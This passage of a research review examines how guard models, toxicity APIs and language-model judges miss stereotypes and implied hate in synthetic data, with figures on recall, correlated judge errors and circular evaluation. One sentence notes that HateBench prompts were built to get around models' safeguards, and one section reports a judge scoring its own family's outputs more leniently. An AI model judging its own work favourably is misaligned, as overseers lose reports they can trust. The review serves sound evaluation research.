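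This flexibility makes results harder to compare. Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes the policy now decides what counts as harmful, and that developers record policy changes no better than they recorded model changes. Two teams could use the same guard model and report different amounts of harmful text simply because their policies differ.

A judge model is a general language model that the developer asks a question about the text. Unlike a guard model, it has no special training in classifying text against a policy. The developer can ask for a yes or no, a rating or an explanation, but the answer depends heavily on the question. For the sentence about Elena, "Is this hate speech?" directs the model to look for hatred, while "Does this text attribute a trait to someone because of their gender?" directs it to look for the stereotype.

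These kinds overlap. The first step in Görge and colleagues' stereotype filter prompts a general model to act as a stereotype classifier, so the model is also a judge model.

### Counts across the whole dataset

A program can use lists of group words to count how often each group appears in a dataset and how often its words occur near words for jobs or traits. The second count helps reveal implicit stereotypes. The sentence about Elena, for example, would add one to the counts for "nurse" and "comforting" near female words. That result is useful only once the program has counted the other texts too, and the totals don't determine whether any particular text is harmful.

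Görge and colleagues tested their representation score on about 50 million tokens of text from news, other websites and Wikipedia. The gender score, which has a maximum of 0.5, was 0.216 for the original text and 0.145 for a version in which other researchers had replaced many gendered words with neutral ones. Short word lists were enough, because after the 30 most frequent words for each gender, adding another changed the score by less than 0.00001.

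Counting words can assign a trait to the wrong person. Language models that record each character's attributes, as in StereoTales, avoid some of these errors, but they are slower and make other mistakes.

Another method compares word embeddings. If the embedding of "nurse" is more similar to those of female words than to those of male words, the model has learned to associate "nurse" with female words. This method can reveal associations that simple counts miss, but Görge and colleagues consider it unsuitable for measuring how often groups appear.

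Dataset builders can also use general tools such as *SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that finds the most common phrases, names and topics in synthetic text. Its fairness test trains a model on the synthetic text and checks whether the model performs equally well for different groups, such as male and female patients. A good result would not show that the text itself is free of stereotypes.

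### Safety filters in SODA

Screening of real datasets has often focused on dangerous or hateful content. Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to create *SODA*, a large dataset of everyday conversations. They kept about 1.5 million of the 2.2 million conversations they started with.

Two filters checked the conversations for safety. Canary, a classifier for conversations, estimated whether a situation called for caution or intervention. The team removed the 4.3% of conversations that Canary marked as needing intervention, usually because they involved crimes or emergencies. Rewire API, an online toxicity detector, scored the conversations for violence, hate and sexually explicit content. The team removed the roughly 1% that scored above 0.5 on any of the three.

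Both filters removed fewer conversations than the basic checks did. For example, the team dropped 11.3% of the conversations for having more than two speakers and 5.6% for having a speaker who was not human. GPT-3.5 also checked whether each of its own conversations included the event it was supposed to be about.

Neither safety filter was meant to find polite stereotypes, but Kim and colleagues took one step against bias. They randomly replaced the names in the conversations with names from the 10,000 most common in American Social Security records from 1990 to 2021. This weakens any link between a name and a role that GPT-3.5 might have introduced. In the sentence about Elena, however, replacing only the names would leave "women", "her" and the stereotype unchanged.

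### Six judges in PersonaHate

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a much more elaborate example. It used eight models to generate text for training hate speech detectors. The prompts asked for a short monologue in which a fictional character expresses positive or negative views about one of 34 groups. After removing refusals, the team had 791,283 texts and needed to identify the hateful ones.

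Six detectors voted on each text. Four were general models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 2 9B), and two were moderation tools (OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3). The yes-or-no question defined hate speech as content that expresses hatred or promotes violence against people because of characteristics such as race, religion or gender. All four general models had generated some of the texts, so they were partly judging their own output.

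To decide how many votes to require, the team tested the judges on 14,385 posts from HateXplain, a collection of social media posts with human labels. The table shows the results in per cent. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful according to the human labels. F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| Votes needed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
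|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 67.8 | 95.9 | 79.4 |
| 4 of 6 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 82.1 |
| 5 of 6 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 80.4 |
| 6 of 6 | 85.2 | 30.7 | 45.1 |

Zhang and colleagues chose four votes because that gave the highest F1. Using six judges raised F1 only slightly above the 81.8 that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku each reached alone. The test was also easier than the real task in one respect, because the team had left out posts that people labelled "offensive" rather than hateful, which are probably among the hardest to classify.

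The vote labelled 109,788 of the generated texts (13.9%) as hateful. Three people then checked a sample of 400, and their majority view matched the vote in 87% of cases, or 98.2% when all three agreed. This agreement is strong, but the reported figures imply that more than half of the sample was hateful, so agreement could be different in the full collection, where most texts are not hateful.

PersonaHate's labels help find hate speech but do not identify polite stereotypes. "No" is the correct answer for the sentence about Elena under the prompt's definition. The team then used the labels to build a training set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, so it had no reason to remove everything the judges flagged.

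Labelling with the judges was slower than checking texts against a word list. Each judge handled about 10,000 texts an hour, and the whole collection took around 80 hours. At the same rate, the 1.35 billion samples in FinePhrase would take more than 15 years, although running many more copies of the judges at once could shorten this.

### CommonSyn and the EU's requirements

Some developers screen synthetic text carefully for quality but leave social bias for later. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (March 2026) introduced CommonSyn, a dataset of 83,184 sentences about everyday situations. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model, a few words, such as "bicycle", "ride" and "street", and it wrote sentences containing all of them.

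A program removed sentences with missing words. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the rest from 1 to 10 for grammar and plausibility, and the team discarded those that scored below 4. The team then selected remaining sentences that were both plausible and different from the others, as measured by comparing their embeddings.

Neither score measures social bias. A sentence about a nurse in a hospital and one about a nurse on a bicycle could count as very different even if both nurses are female. The plausibility rating might even favour stereotypes if the judge rated a male nurse as less plausible than a female one, which the paper did not test.

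Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language models can encode gender and racial biases, but they leave a systematic evaluation of CommonSyn's biases to future work. They stress that the dataset should be evaluated before people use applications built with it, and encourage users to filter or debias it as needed.

European law will require such checks for some uses. Under the current text of the EU AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers of high-risk AI systems must examine their training data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Under amendments published by the Council of the EU (2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product legislation.

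## Why do detectors miss harmful samples?

The checks that European law will require depend on detectors, which miss a lot of harmful text. They miss some of it because developers built them for another purpose or trained them on another kind of writing, and a better model can often fix this. They miss other harm because it is in a pattern across many texts, which a detector cannot find by checking one text at a time.

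### Polite stereotypes

Perspective API measures rudeness, and many stereotypes are polite, so a text can repeat one and still correctly receive a low toxicity score.

Cignarella and colleagues describe a theory from social psychology that helps explain why stereotypes can sound pleasant. It sorts beliefs about groups by warmth and competence, and a group can rank high on one and low on the other. For example, people often regard older people as kind but not very capable. A synthetic dialogue might repeat this stereotype without using a rude word, as in "Our older volunteers are so patient with visitors, and the young ones deal with the computers."

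Researchers nevertheless used Perspective to measure many things other than rudeness. In their review, Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais et al., who compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with people's judgments of political incivility. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

F1 combines precision and recall, and is closer to the lower of the two. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.33 would mean that the detector missed two-thirds of the uncivil tweets and that two-thirds of its flags were wrong. The same score could also result from perfect precision and 20% recall. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, a program that flagged every tweet would also score 0.33.

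The review's other examples are similar. One study found that Perspective detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. Another found that it detected hate speech very poorly in realistic conditions, though still better than academic models did. Perspective's record may look worse than its competitors' partly because its developer, Jigsaw, published more about it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that no comparable evidence exists for closed services.

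### Implied harm

Sometimes a reader has to work out what is harmful about a text. Lin and Li contrast "Women are weak", which states a bias openly, with "women cry", which only suggests emotional weakness. They also compare "She daydreams about being a doctor" with "He pursues his dream of being a doctor". All the words are harmless, but daydreaming suggests less determination than pursuing a dream.

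A classifier trained on labelled examples learns which words tend to go with which label. Slurs and threats are useful clues. In many collections of hate speech, so are the names of the groups under attack. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, analysed five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five missed hate expressed in coded messages, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. (The same reliance on group names causes false alarms on harmless text.)

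Researchers have built tests that cover more than slurs since at least 2021. HateCheck (2021) uses short sentences to test detectors on one feature of language at a time, such as reclaimed slurs. Latent Hatred (2021) collects social media posts with implied hate. For ToxiGen (2022), researchers used GPT-3 to write 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). Detectors fine-tuned on those statements became better at recognising implicit toxicity.

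The weakness persists in newer tests. *SoftHateBench* (2026) contains 4,745 texts that present hostile views of 28 groups as calm, reasonable-sounding arguments. Classifiers, general language models and safety models all did worse on these texts than on openly hateful ones.

*BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) tested moderation tools on Implicit Toxicity, a dataset in which a reader has to infer the bias. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from 2024, judged 34.6% of the texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 0.25% of the texts, so it missed something harmful in at least 65.15%. Its recall was therefore at most 34.6 / (34.6 + 65.15), or about 35%, which assumes that every correct judgment was a flag on a harmful text. The same calculation gives a maximum of 28% for ShieldGemma and 26% for OpenAI's moderation tool.

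### Guard models and stereotypes

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test on stereotypes. The researchers combined twelve English datasets with 46,781 texts in total, about 70% of them biased. Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 56%, so it missed 44% of the biased texts. Recall rose to 64% when the researchers added ten similar labelled examples to each prompt.

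These averages hide large differences between kinds of text. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) for Llama Guard 3 and a much larger general model from 2024, both with ten examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Content | Llama Guard 3 | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hateful posts | 90 | 92 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic statements by GPT-3 | 84 | 82 |
| Latent Hatred | Implied hate | 81 | 99 |
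| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 50 | 95 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36 | 76 |
| WinoBias | Links between jobs and gender | Under 1 | 42–50 |

The study includes no unbiased texts from Latent Hatred or CrowS-Pairs, so no flag on them can be wrong. With a precision of 1, the formula for F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) can be rearranged to give recall:

*R* = F1 / (2 − F1).

Llama Guard 3 found about 68% of the implied hate in Latent Hatred but only 34% of the stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs. It is fairly good at detecting hate that avoids slurs, at least in the older Latent Hatred dataset, but poor at detecting generalisations that express no hatred. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that guard models are not sufficient for finding social bias, a task their developers did not design them for.

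Llama Guard 4, the next version, did no better on logic puzzles, a more unusual kind of text. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) describes a test of the model on puzzles whose solutions fit a stereotype, contradict one or avoid the subject. Although the prompt asked about fairness as well as safety, the model flagged at most two of 504 puzzle variants in each setting. All the flagged puzzles involved health conditions, and the model classified them as defamation of a real person. Few readers would call a stereotyped puzzle hateful, but a dataset full of them would pass the filter almost untouched.

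Biased conversations can also pass a filter when the user never states the stereotype. In *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini played a user who asked six models about topics related to a stereotype without stating it. The researchers ran the ShieldGemma filter on every question and answer, and treated a conversation as blocked from the point where a score first reached 0.5. Some of the answers that passed were still biased. In an older test with fixed and more aggressive scripts, the filter blocked most conversations by the fifth turn. GPT-4o-mini also judged which answers were biased, so the exact amount of bias that remained is uncertain.

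### Missing context

The same words can be biased in one setting and harmless in another. Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, give the example of the comment "UR hot!" It is an unwanted remark about appearance in reply to a woman who wrote that she loves tennis, but it probably isn't biased in reply to someone who asked "Do I look ok?" A detector that receives only the comment has to give both cases the same score.

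Anyone screening synthetic text has an advantage because the prompt is usually available. A hateful line may belong in the text if the prompt asked for a bigoted character in a novel, but not if it asked for a job advertisement. Perspective can take the prompt into account only as part of the text it scores.

Perspective's 501-character limit also removes context. In a 200-word story, the main character's job, education and income could all appear in the unscored part. Developers can split a long text into pieces and score each one, but then the character's name may be in one piece and the stereotype in another.

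A detector that reads only the opening of a long conversation would also miss any bias that first appears later. When Hida and colleagues extended their conversations from five turns to ten, another 8% to 11% of them, depending on the model, contained their first biased answer in the second half.

### Other languages

A detector can give equally harmful text different scores in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the English insult but keep the Hindi one.

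Detectors can also overrate toxicity. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and Cresci (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as significantly more toxic than text in other languages, including when they compared translations. A developer who applied one threshold to a multilingual dataset would therefore remove too much German and, if the Hindi word is typical, too little Hindi. One word is weak evidence for a whole language, but the difference between the two scores is very large.

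Detectors probably miss harmful samples because their training data is uneven. Nobody outside Jigsaw can confirm this for Perspective, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the data or what instructions they followed in each language.

Many of the stereotypes in the StereoTales audit appeared in only one or two languages, so a detector built around English examples may miss them. Majumdar and colleagues tested guard models only in English, and Hida and colleagues used only English conversations, so their results could be too optimistic for other languages.

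### Online comments and machine-written prose

Developers trained many detectors on online comments, where hostility often comes with insults, swearing and careless spelling. An instruction-tuned model's prose is usually tidy and polite. A detector that relies on these signs of hostility will find few of them in a fictional biography written by such a model, even if the biography contains a stereotype.

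In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) collected people's ratings of civility in news and found that toxicity models such as Perspective were also inadequate for analysing it. More recently, Fan and colleagues reported that a classifier trained on ToxiGen correctly judged 90% of ToxiGen's own test statements but only 41% of the texts in the Implicit Toxicity dataset.

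*HateBench* (2025) provides the most direct evidence about machine-written hate. The study collected 7,838 texts about 34 groups from six language models, often using prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards, and people labelled each text. It concludes that detectors work well on machine-written text in general but worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4.

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with nine detectors, including several from the original study. Recall on the original texts ranged from 77% to 92%, with Perspective at 87%. The team chose each detector's threshold to maximize F1, so a developer would probably get lower recall on new text.

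The next table shows Perspective's F1 for each generator. The last column is the F1 of a program that flags every text, calculated from the share of hateful texts.

| Generator | Hateful texts | Perspective | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
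| OPT | 27% | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Perspective's F1 score drops from 0.93 on GPT-3.5 texts to 0.61 on GPT-4 texts, but this drop may overstate how much harder newer models are to screen. F1 tends to fall when harmful texts are rarer, as they are in the GPT-4 set, even if the detector works equally well. For instance, a detector with a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 16% would score about 0.93 on the GPT-3.5 texts and 0.81 on the GPT-4 texts. The rarity of harmful texts could therefore explain more than a third of the drop.

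The rest of the drop is probably real, but the generator's age does not fully explain it. Perspective did slightly worse on texts from OPT, a 2022 model, than on texts from the newer GPT-4. Truncation does not explain the drop for GPT-4 either, since its texts averaged 48 words.

Results on human writing also cast doubt on the idea that detectors fail because they learned from human comments. On a separate set of human-written comments, Perspective's F1 was 0.48, lower than its score on text from any of the six generators. The other detectors with a result for human comments also did worse on them than on the machine-written texts overall. One possible reason is that a model told to write hate speech produces blunt, typical examples. The thresholds, which the team appears to have tuned on machine-written text, may also have been wrong for the comments.

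Both HateBench studies requested hostile writing, so neither covers ordinary synthetic text. The replication also could not measure recall on the newer OpenAI models GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20B, both from 2025, because they produced no hateful texts in response to the old prompts.

### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Recall depends on labels, and people often disagree about which texts are harmful. According to Kath and colleagues, ToxiGen's human raters reached only moderate agreement about harmfulness, intent and stereotyping because most of the statements were implicit. Field and Tsvetkov considered human judgments of subtle bias so unreliable that they designed a method to work without them.

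Disagreement among annotators leads to misses when a developer reduces their opinions to one label. Suppose ten people read a text and three find it harmful. A majority vote labels it harmless, and a detector trained on that label learns to classify similar texts as harmless. If those three are the only readers who belong to the group the text describes, they may well understand it better than the other seven.

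Some disagreement about which texts are harmful comes from differences between readers. Kath and colleagues describe research in which people who strongly tend to put themselves down labelled more messages as harmful. No single training label for such a message can be right for everyone. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that a detector's score should reflect how much people agree, which would at least help identify disputed texts.

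Clear instructions can help people agree on which answers are biased. For DyMT-ESB, three of the researchers independently labelled 125 answers using the same guidelines. Their agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But they were colleagues who had worked on the same definition of bias, so a more varied group would probably agree less.

### Scores that change over time

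A text can also pass a filter because the company behind the detector has changed the detector. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) describe the rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts mentioned earlier, which they did in February 2023, more than two years after its original scoring. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, while only 232 changed in the other direction. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but the counts in its table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

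A dataset builder who used a threshold of 0.5 in both years would have kept thousands of prompts in 2023 that the filter removed in 2020. Companies retrain detectors partly to correct mistakes, and some of the old flags were probably wrong. Without version numbers or notes on what changed, a user cannot tell which of these prompts are corrected mistakes and which are new misses.

The changes also affected comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd in a ranking from least to most toxic. On another measure, a method for reducing toxicity appeared to improve from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, although its outputs were the same. The researchers found no announcement that explained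 such a large difference.

### What newer detectors improve

Models given a written policy do best where older tools measure the wrong thing. Fan and colleagues gave general language models definitions of different kinds of bias and rules for judging a text. With these, GPT-4o's accuracy on the Implicit Toxicity dataset rose from 54% to 75%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 31% to 71%. Their own detector, trained to reason through such rules, reached 81%.

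The rules helped little on ToxiGen, where GPT-4o improved by less than two percentage points. In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B with a policy and ten examples missed only about 5% of biased texts but wrongly flagged 56% of harmless ones. Such gains in recall come partly from flagging far more text.

Many newer models can also read a whole story together with the prompt that produced it, which avoids the 501-character limit and makes it easier to distinguish a bigoted character from a bigoted text. Kath and colleagues describe this use of context as one of the main advantages of language models over older classifiers. But they add that checking every text with a large model is often too slow and expensive, so companies tend to use one only for difficult cases.

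When a cheaper detector selects which texts a better model checks, any text it misses never reaches the better model. For example, the stereotype filter by Görge and colleagues would skip "Elena has a gift for comforting people" because it contains no word from the filter's lists of words for social groups.

Multilingual moderation has improved unevenly. Becker and colleagues cite PolyGuard, a moderation model that covers 17 languages, as an improvement, but also cite a test in Southeast Asian languages that found continuing problems with slang and implied hate.

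Progress is less evident on machine-written hate. On the GPT-4 texts in HateBench, OpenAI's newer moderation model scored 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 of the model it replaced. The best result, 0.75, came from TweetHate, a classifier whose name suggests it was trained on Twitter data.

No model can settle disagreements about what counts as harmful. A written policy shows which definition the developer chose, but people who disagree with that definition will still disagree with the results. Unannounced changes to the detector are easier to avoid because users can choose a downloadable model.

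### Why reading one text at a time is not enough

Lin and Li reproduce two reference letters that a language model wrote for 22-year-old students at the same university. The letter for Kelly, a woman, praises her teamwork and interpersonal skills, while the one for Joseph, a man, praises his leadership and calls him a role model. Either student would probably be happy with their letter, and an editor would have no reason to reject it. The difference is visible only when someone reads both, and it could be a coincidence unless other pairs show it too.

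*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) gives a simpler example of dataset-level bias. Ordinary phrases like "he was a doctor" can create bias if a model makes doctors male more often than any other gender. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) makes a similar point about Sparrow, a chatbot with a rule against stereotypes. Sparrow could always obey the rule, never claiming that women make bad scientists, and still rarely mention a woman when users ask about notable scientists.

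A detector that reads one text at a time cannot find this kind of bias, because its verdict depends only on that text and is the same whichever dataset the text appears in. Suppose there are two sets of 500 biographies of nurses. In the skewed set, as in the earlier example, 480 are about women and 20 are about men. In the balanced set, 250 are about women, and all 250 also appear in the skewed set.

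If the detector passes the biographies of women, the skewed set doesn't change. If it flags them all, only the biographies of men remain, 20 in one set and 250 in the other. No verdict on the biographies of women is right for both sets, because whether one is a problem depends on how many similar biographies are in its set.

Greater accuracy would not change this, since even a perfect detector would pass every biography, as in the earlier example.

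A developer could balance the skewed set by deleting 460 of the 480 biographies of women, but nothing in the texts determines which 460. A program could randomly delete each one with a probability of about 96%. That number comes from counting the nurses in this dataset and would be wrong for almost any other.

This argument also changes how to interpret Llama Guard 3's near-zero score on WinoBias. The sentences in that dataset link occupations with men or women. A sentence about a female nurse is usually harmless by itself, so a detector that reads texts one at a time may well be right to pass it. Detectors can learn to recognise such links, since Majumdar and colleagues trained a classifier that scored between 92 and 99 on WinoBias. But filtering out every sentence that links women with nursing would leave only male nurses in the dataset.

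Consistent with this argument, *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that two recent guard models flagged none of the texts in several datasets for the stereotype each dataset carried.

Screening texts one at a time can still reduce some dataset-level bias. If many biographies state that women are naturally caring, removing those sentences weakens the link between women and caring across the dataset. It doesn't affect biographies that each describe a caring woman without generalizing about women.

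A detector has to receive more than one text to find the rest. A language model given a few hundred biographies at once might well detect that nearly all the nurses are women. This would serve the same purpose as a dataset-level count, and someone would still have to decide which groups and traits to compare.

Field and Tsvetkov consider a comment biased if the person would have received different text had their gender been different. Researchers can only estimate this for human comments, but with synthetic text, a dataset builder can run the same prompt again with a different name and compare the results, as with the letters for Kelly and Joseph. Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, the builder would need many such pairs for every attribute.

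## Can a language model judge bias in another model's text?

After counting traits and comparing paired texts, a dataset builder still has to decide which differences are harmful. Developers increasingly leave that decision to a judge model. Judge models' ratings match people's well on some questions about bias and poorly on others, and different judge models often make the same mistakes.

### Why developers use judge models

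Kath and colleagues say that language models, unlike older classifiers, can read a policy, consider what a writer intended and explain why a text breaks a rule. Language model judges also cost far less than human ones. When Becker and colleagues repeated the HateBench study, they generated 16,524 texts, too many to label by hand, and judged them with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, on a budget of $15.

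The main worry is that the judge and the generator learned from similar data. If that data often links poverty with a lack of education, the generator may repeat the link and the judge may fail to flag it. The judge would then miss the biases that the generator produces most often.

### How people and models rated the same stereotypes

Le Jeune and colleagues tested how closely models' ratings of harm match people's. First, 247 participants in the United Kingdom rated the 1,580 associations from the story audit. The team then gave the same instructions and questions to the 23 models that had written the stories. Each model rated every association three times, including those that only other models had produced.

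The team compared the average ratings with Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of ratings order the same items. If *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks, *n* is the number of items and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. If people rank four associations 1, 2, 3, 4 and models swap the first two, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

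The correlation between people's and models' ratings was 0.62, which is moderate. Even an ideal judge would have fallen short of 1, because only about eight people rated each association and another eight would have given somewhat different averages. *AccessEval* (2025) reports higher correlations, 0.78 to 0.86, for three judges that rated answers for bias about disability. But its scale gave the lowest score to refusals, which are easy to recognise, so the task was probably easier.

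Spearman's correlation ignores the level of the ratings, so a judge that rated everything a full point too low could still have a correlation of 1. In StereoTales, the models' average rating was 0.11 points below people's on the five-point scale, but the difference depended on the subject. Models rated harm 0.13 to 0.31 points lower than people did for associations involving attributes such as age, religion, immigration status, education and income, and 0.12 points higher for those involving gender.

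These gaps are small, but large enough to move a borderline association across a cut-off. Google's models were generally more lenient and most of OpenAI's were harsher, but after the team adjusted for this, models from American, European and Chinese companies underrated much the same subjects. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training, and caution that different raters might have produced a different list of subjects.

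### Models that write what they would call harmful

A model can recognise a stereotype when asked about it and still use it in a story. *Phare* (2025), an earlier study led by Le Jeune, tested this by asking models to evaluate patterns from their own stories. The models often rejected patterns they had generated involving gender, religion and profession.

The rating task states the stereotype outright, as BBQ questions do, and a request for a story does not. The direction of a stereotype matters too. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave seven recent models sentences with a blank to fill with the name of a group. The models refused 8.7% of the sentences that linked a caste with a negative trait, such as being polluted, but only 1.0% of those with a positive trait, such as purity. When they answered, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group. (All the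 researchers work at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company.)

A developer can use this gap by having a model check its own output, but the check is weak on some subjects where harmful associations are common. Many of the harmful associations in the StereoTales stories involved education, employment and income, which were also among the subjects where models most underrated harm.

The models in the rating experiment also had help that a filter usually lacks, because Le Jeune and colleagues had already found the associations by counting. The models only had to rate a stated pattern. A judge that reads one text at a time cannot find these associations, so judges may be more useful for deciding which of the counted associations matter.

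### When two judges miss the same texts

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two judges each miss 30% of harmful texts, and a filter removes any text that either judge flags. If their errors are independent, the filter misses 9% of harmful texts (0.3 × 0.3). If both judges miss the same texts, it still misses 30%.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If *m* is the share that each judge misses and ρ is now the ordinary correlation between their misses,

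P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*) = 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

Two studies give an idea of realistic correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two answers. The judges were five small models from 2024, each with two prompts, and three leading models from 2026 (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5).

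| Judges | Correlation between errors | Missed by both, per 1,000 harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 90 |
| Small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 134 |
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 172 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 208 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 300 |

The last column shows each study's correlation applied to the invented judges. Neither study tested judgments of social bias, so these values are illustrations rather than estimates.

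The three leading models were correct about 92% of the time, far more often than the small models, but they tended to be wrong on the same items. On pairs of answers chosen to test safety, their accuracy fell to 71%, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60.

Larger panels have the same problem. The number of independent judges that would give as much information as *n* correlated ones is roughly

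*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the three leading models to about 1.4. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that 32 judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, though, because people often disagreed about the sentences Kohli used, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct.

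Combining judges' votes did little to improve accuracy. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time on one dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on another it was 6.5 percentage points worse than its best member. In PersonaHate, the combined vote of six judges barely outperformed the best single judge.

Mixing different kinds of judges helps more. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel of eleven models of both kinds was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the small models were less accurate, and the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

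Shared errors also affect how a judge rates another model's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge that shares a generator's stereotypes could similarly pass a stereotyped text as normal.

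### Circular evaluation

Using the same detector to filter the training data and grade the trained model can hide the detector's errors. Suppose a detector removes 700 of 1,000 harmful texts. If the developer checks the remaining 300 with the same detector and threshold, the detector will flag none of them, and the dataset will look clean. A model trained on the dataset may write similar texts, which the detector is likely to miss as well.

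A second detector that also misses 30% of harmful texts would find 210 of the 300 that the first one missed if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would find only 92.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers used Perspective API's scores to label training data for toxicity and hate speech detectors, then tested the resulting models against Perspective's own scores or on benchmarks labelled with them. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes could score well because the test labels contained the same mistakes.

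Google and DeepMind also reported using Perspective to remove flagged text from their language models' pretraining data. Perspective wrongly flags a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQIA+ content, so such a filter removes too much of both. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this leaves models worse at understanding these communities. Testing the models with Perspective would not reveal the problem, because a toxicity score doesn't measure how well a model understands a dialect. Hartmann and colleagues based their argument on a review of published work and did not measure how much the errors grew.

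Circular evaluation will continue after Perspective closes, because developers can use a judge model in the same way. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a judge scores a model too highly because the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to grade open-ended answers from seven models, including its own. On one task, completing sentences about social groups, its stereotype score was 0.57, compared with an average of 0.82 across models. GPT-5.4-mini may really have been less biased, but an unrelated judge would have provided better evidence.

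Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a measuring tool must be independent of what it evaluates. Using a different company's model gives some independence, but the correlations between leading models suggest that it isn't enough. Human labels provide a more independent check.

### Tests against human labels

Simple agreement with human labels can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose two raters each flag 10% of texts at random. They will agree 82% of the time, mostly because both leave the same texts unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

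κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The random raters have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 judges, the correction lowered agreement by 34 to 41 percentage points on a benchmark of chatbot answers.

Researchers have compared language-model judges with people on several kinds of bias. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) covers BBQ answers and longer conversations. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tests whether a judge can identify which group an answer favours in areas such as hiring and housing. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) covers single steps in a model's reasoning, and *CoBia* (2025) covers conversations designed to bring out hidden bias. The table also includes the conversations from Hida and colleagues.

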